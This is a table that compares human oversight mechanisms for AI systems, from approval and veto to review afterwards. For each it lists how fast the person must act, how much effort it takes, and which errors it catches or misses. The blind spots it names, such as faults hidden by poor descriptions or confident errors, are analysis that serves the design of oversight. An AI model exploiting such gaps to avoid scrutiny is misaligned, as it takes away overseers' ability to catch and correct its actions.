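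| Mechanism | Speed needed from the person | Human effort | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval** | Low, because the action waits, unless a queue builds up | High if it covers every action | Faults that show in the request | Faults hidden by a poor description, or buried among routine requests |
| **Veto** | Before the window closes | Moderate to high | Clear faults in a single action | Anything nobody examines in time |
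| **Supervision** | Faster than the harm | Long attention, few actions | Runs of errors and visible breakdowns | Scattered errors and instant harm |
| **Deferral** | Usually minutes, but requests can arrive together | Low to moderate | Errors in cases the system doubts | Confident errors |
| **Takeover** | Often seconds | Low until the request, then high | Situations the system knows it can't handle | Sudden dangers and limits the system doesn't detect |
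| **Decision support** | The person's own pace | High, because the person decides each case | Bad advice that the person can check independently | Convincing bad advice, and errors that both make |
| **Shared work** | The pace of the work | High | Misunderstood goals and missing preferences | Faults in parts that each leaves to the other |
| **AI that monitors a person** | None to trigger it, but fast if the person must override it | Low, unless alerts are frequent | The person's mistakes of a kind the system can detect | Mistakes outside its design, or behind ignored warnings |
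| **Limits set in advance** | None while the system runs | Mostly at the start, then for revisions | Actions outside the limits | Wrong decisions inside the limits |
| **Review afterwards** | None before the action | Adjustable through the sample size | Patterns, and errors that someone can still reverse | Permanent harm, and rare faults outside the sample |
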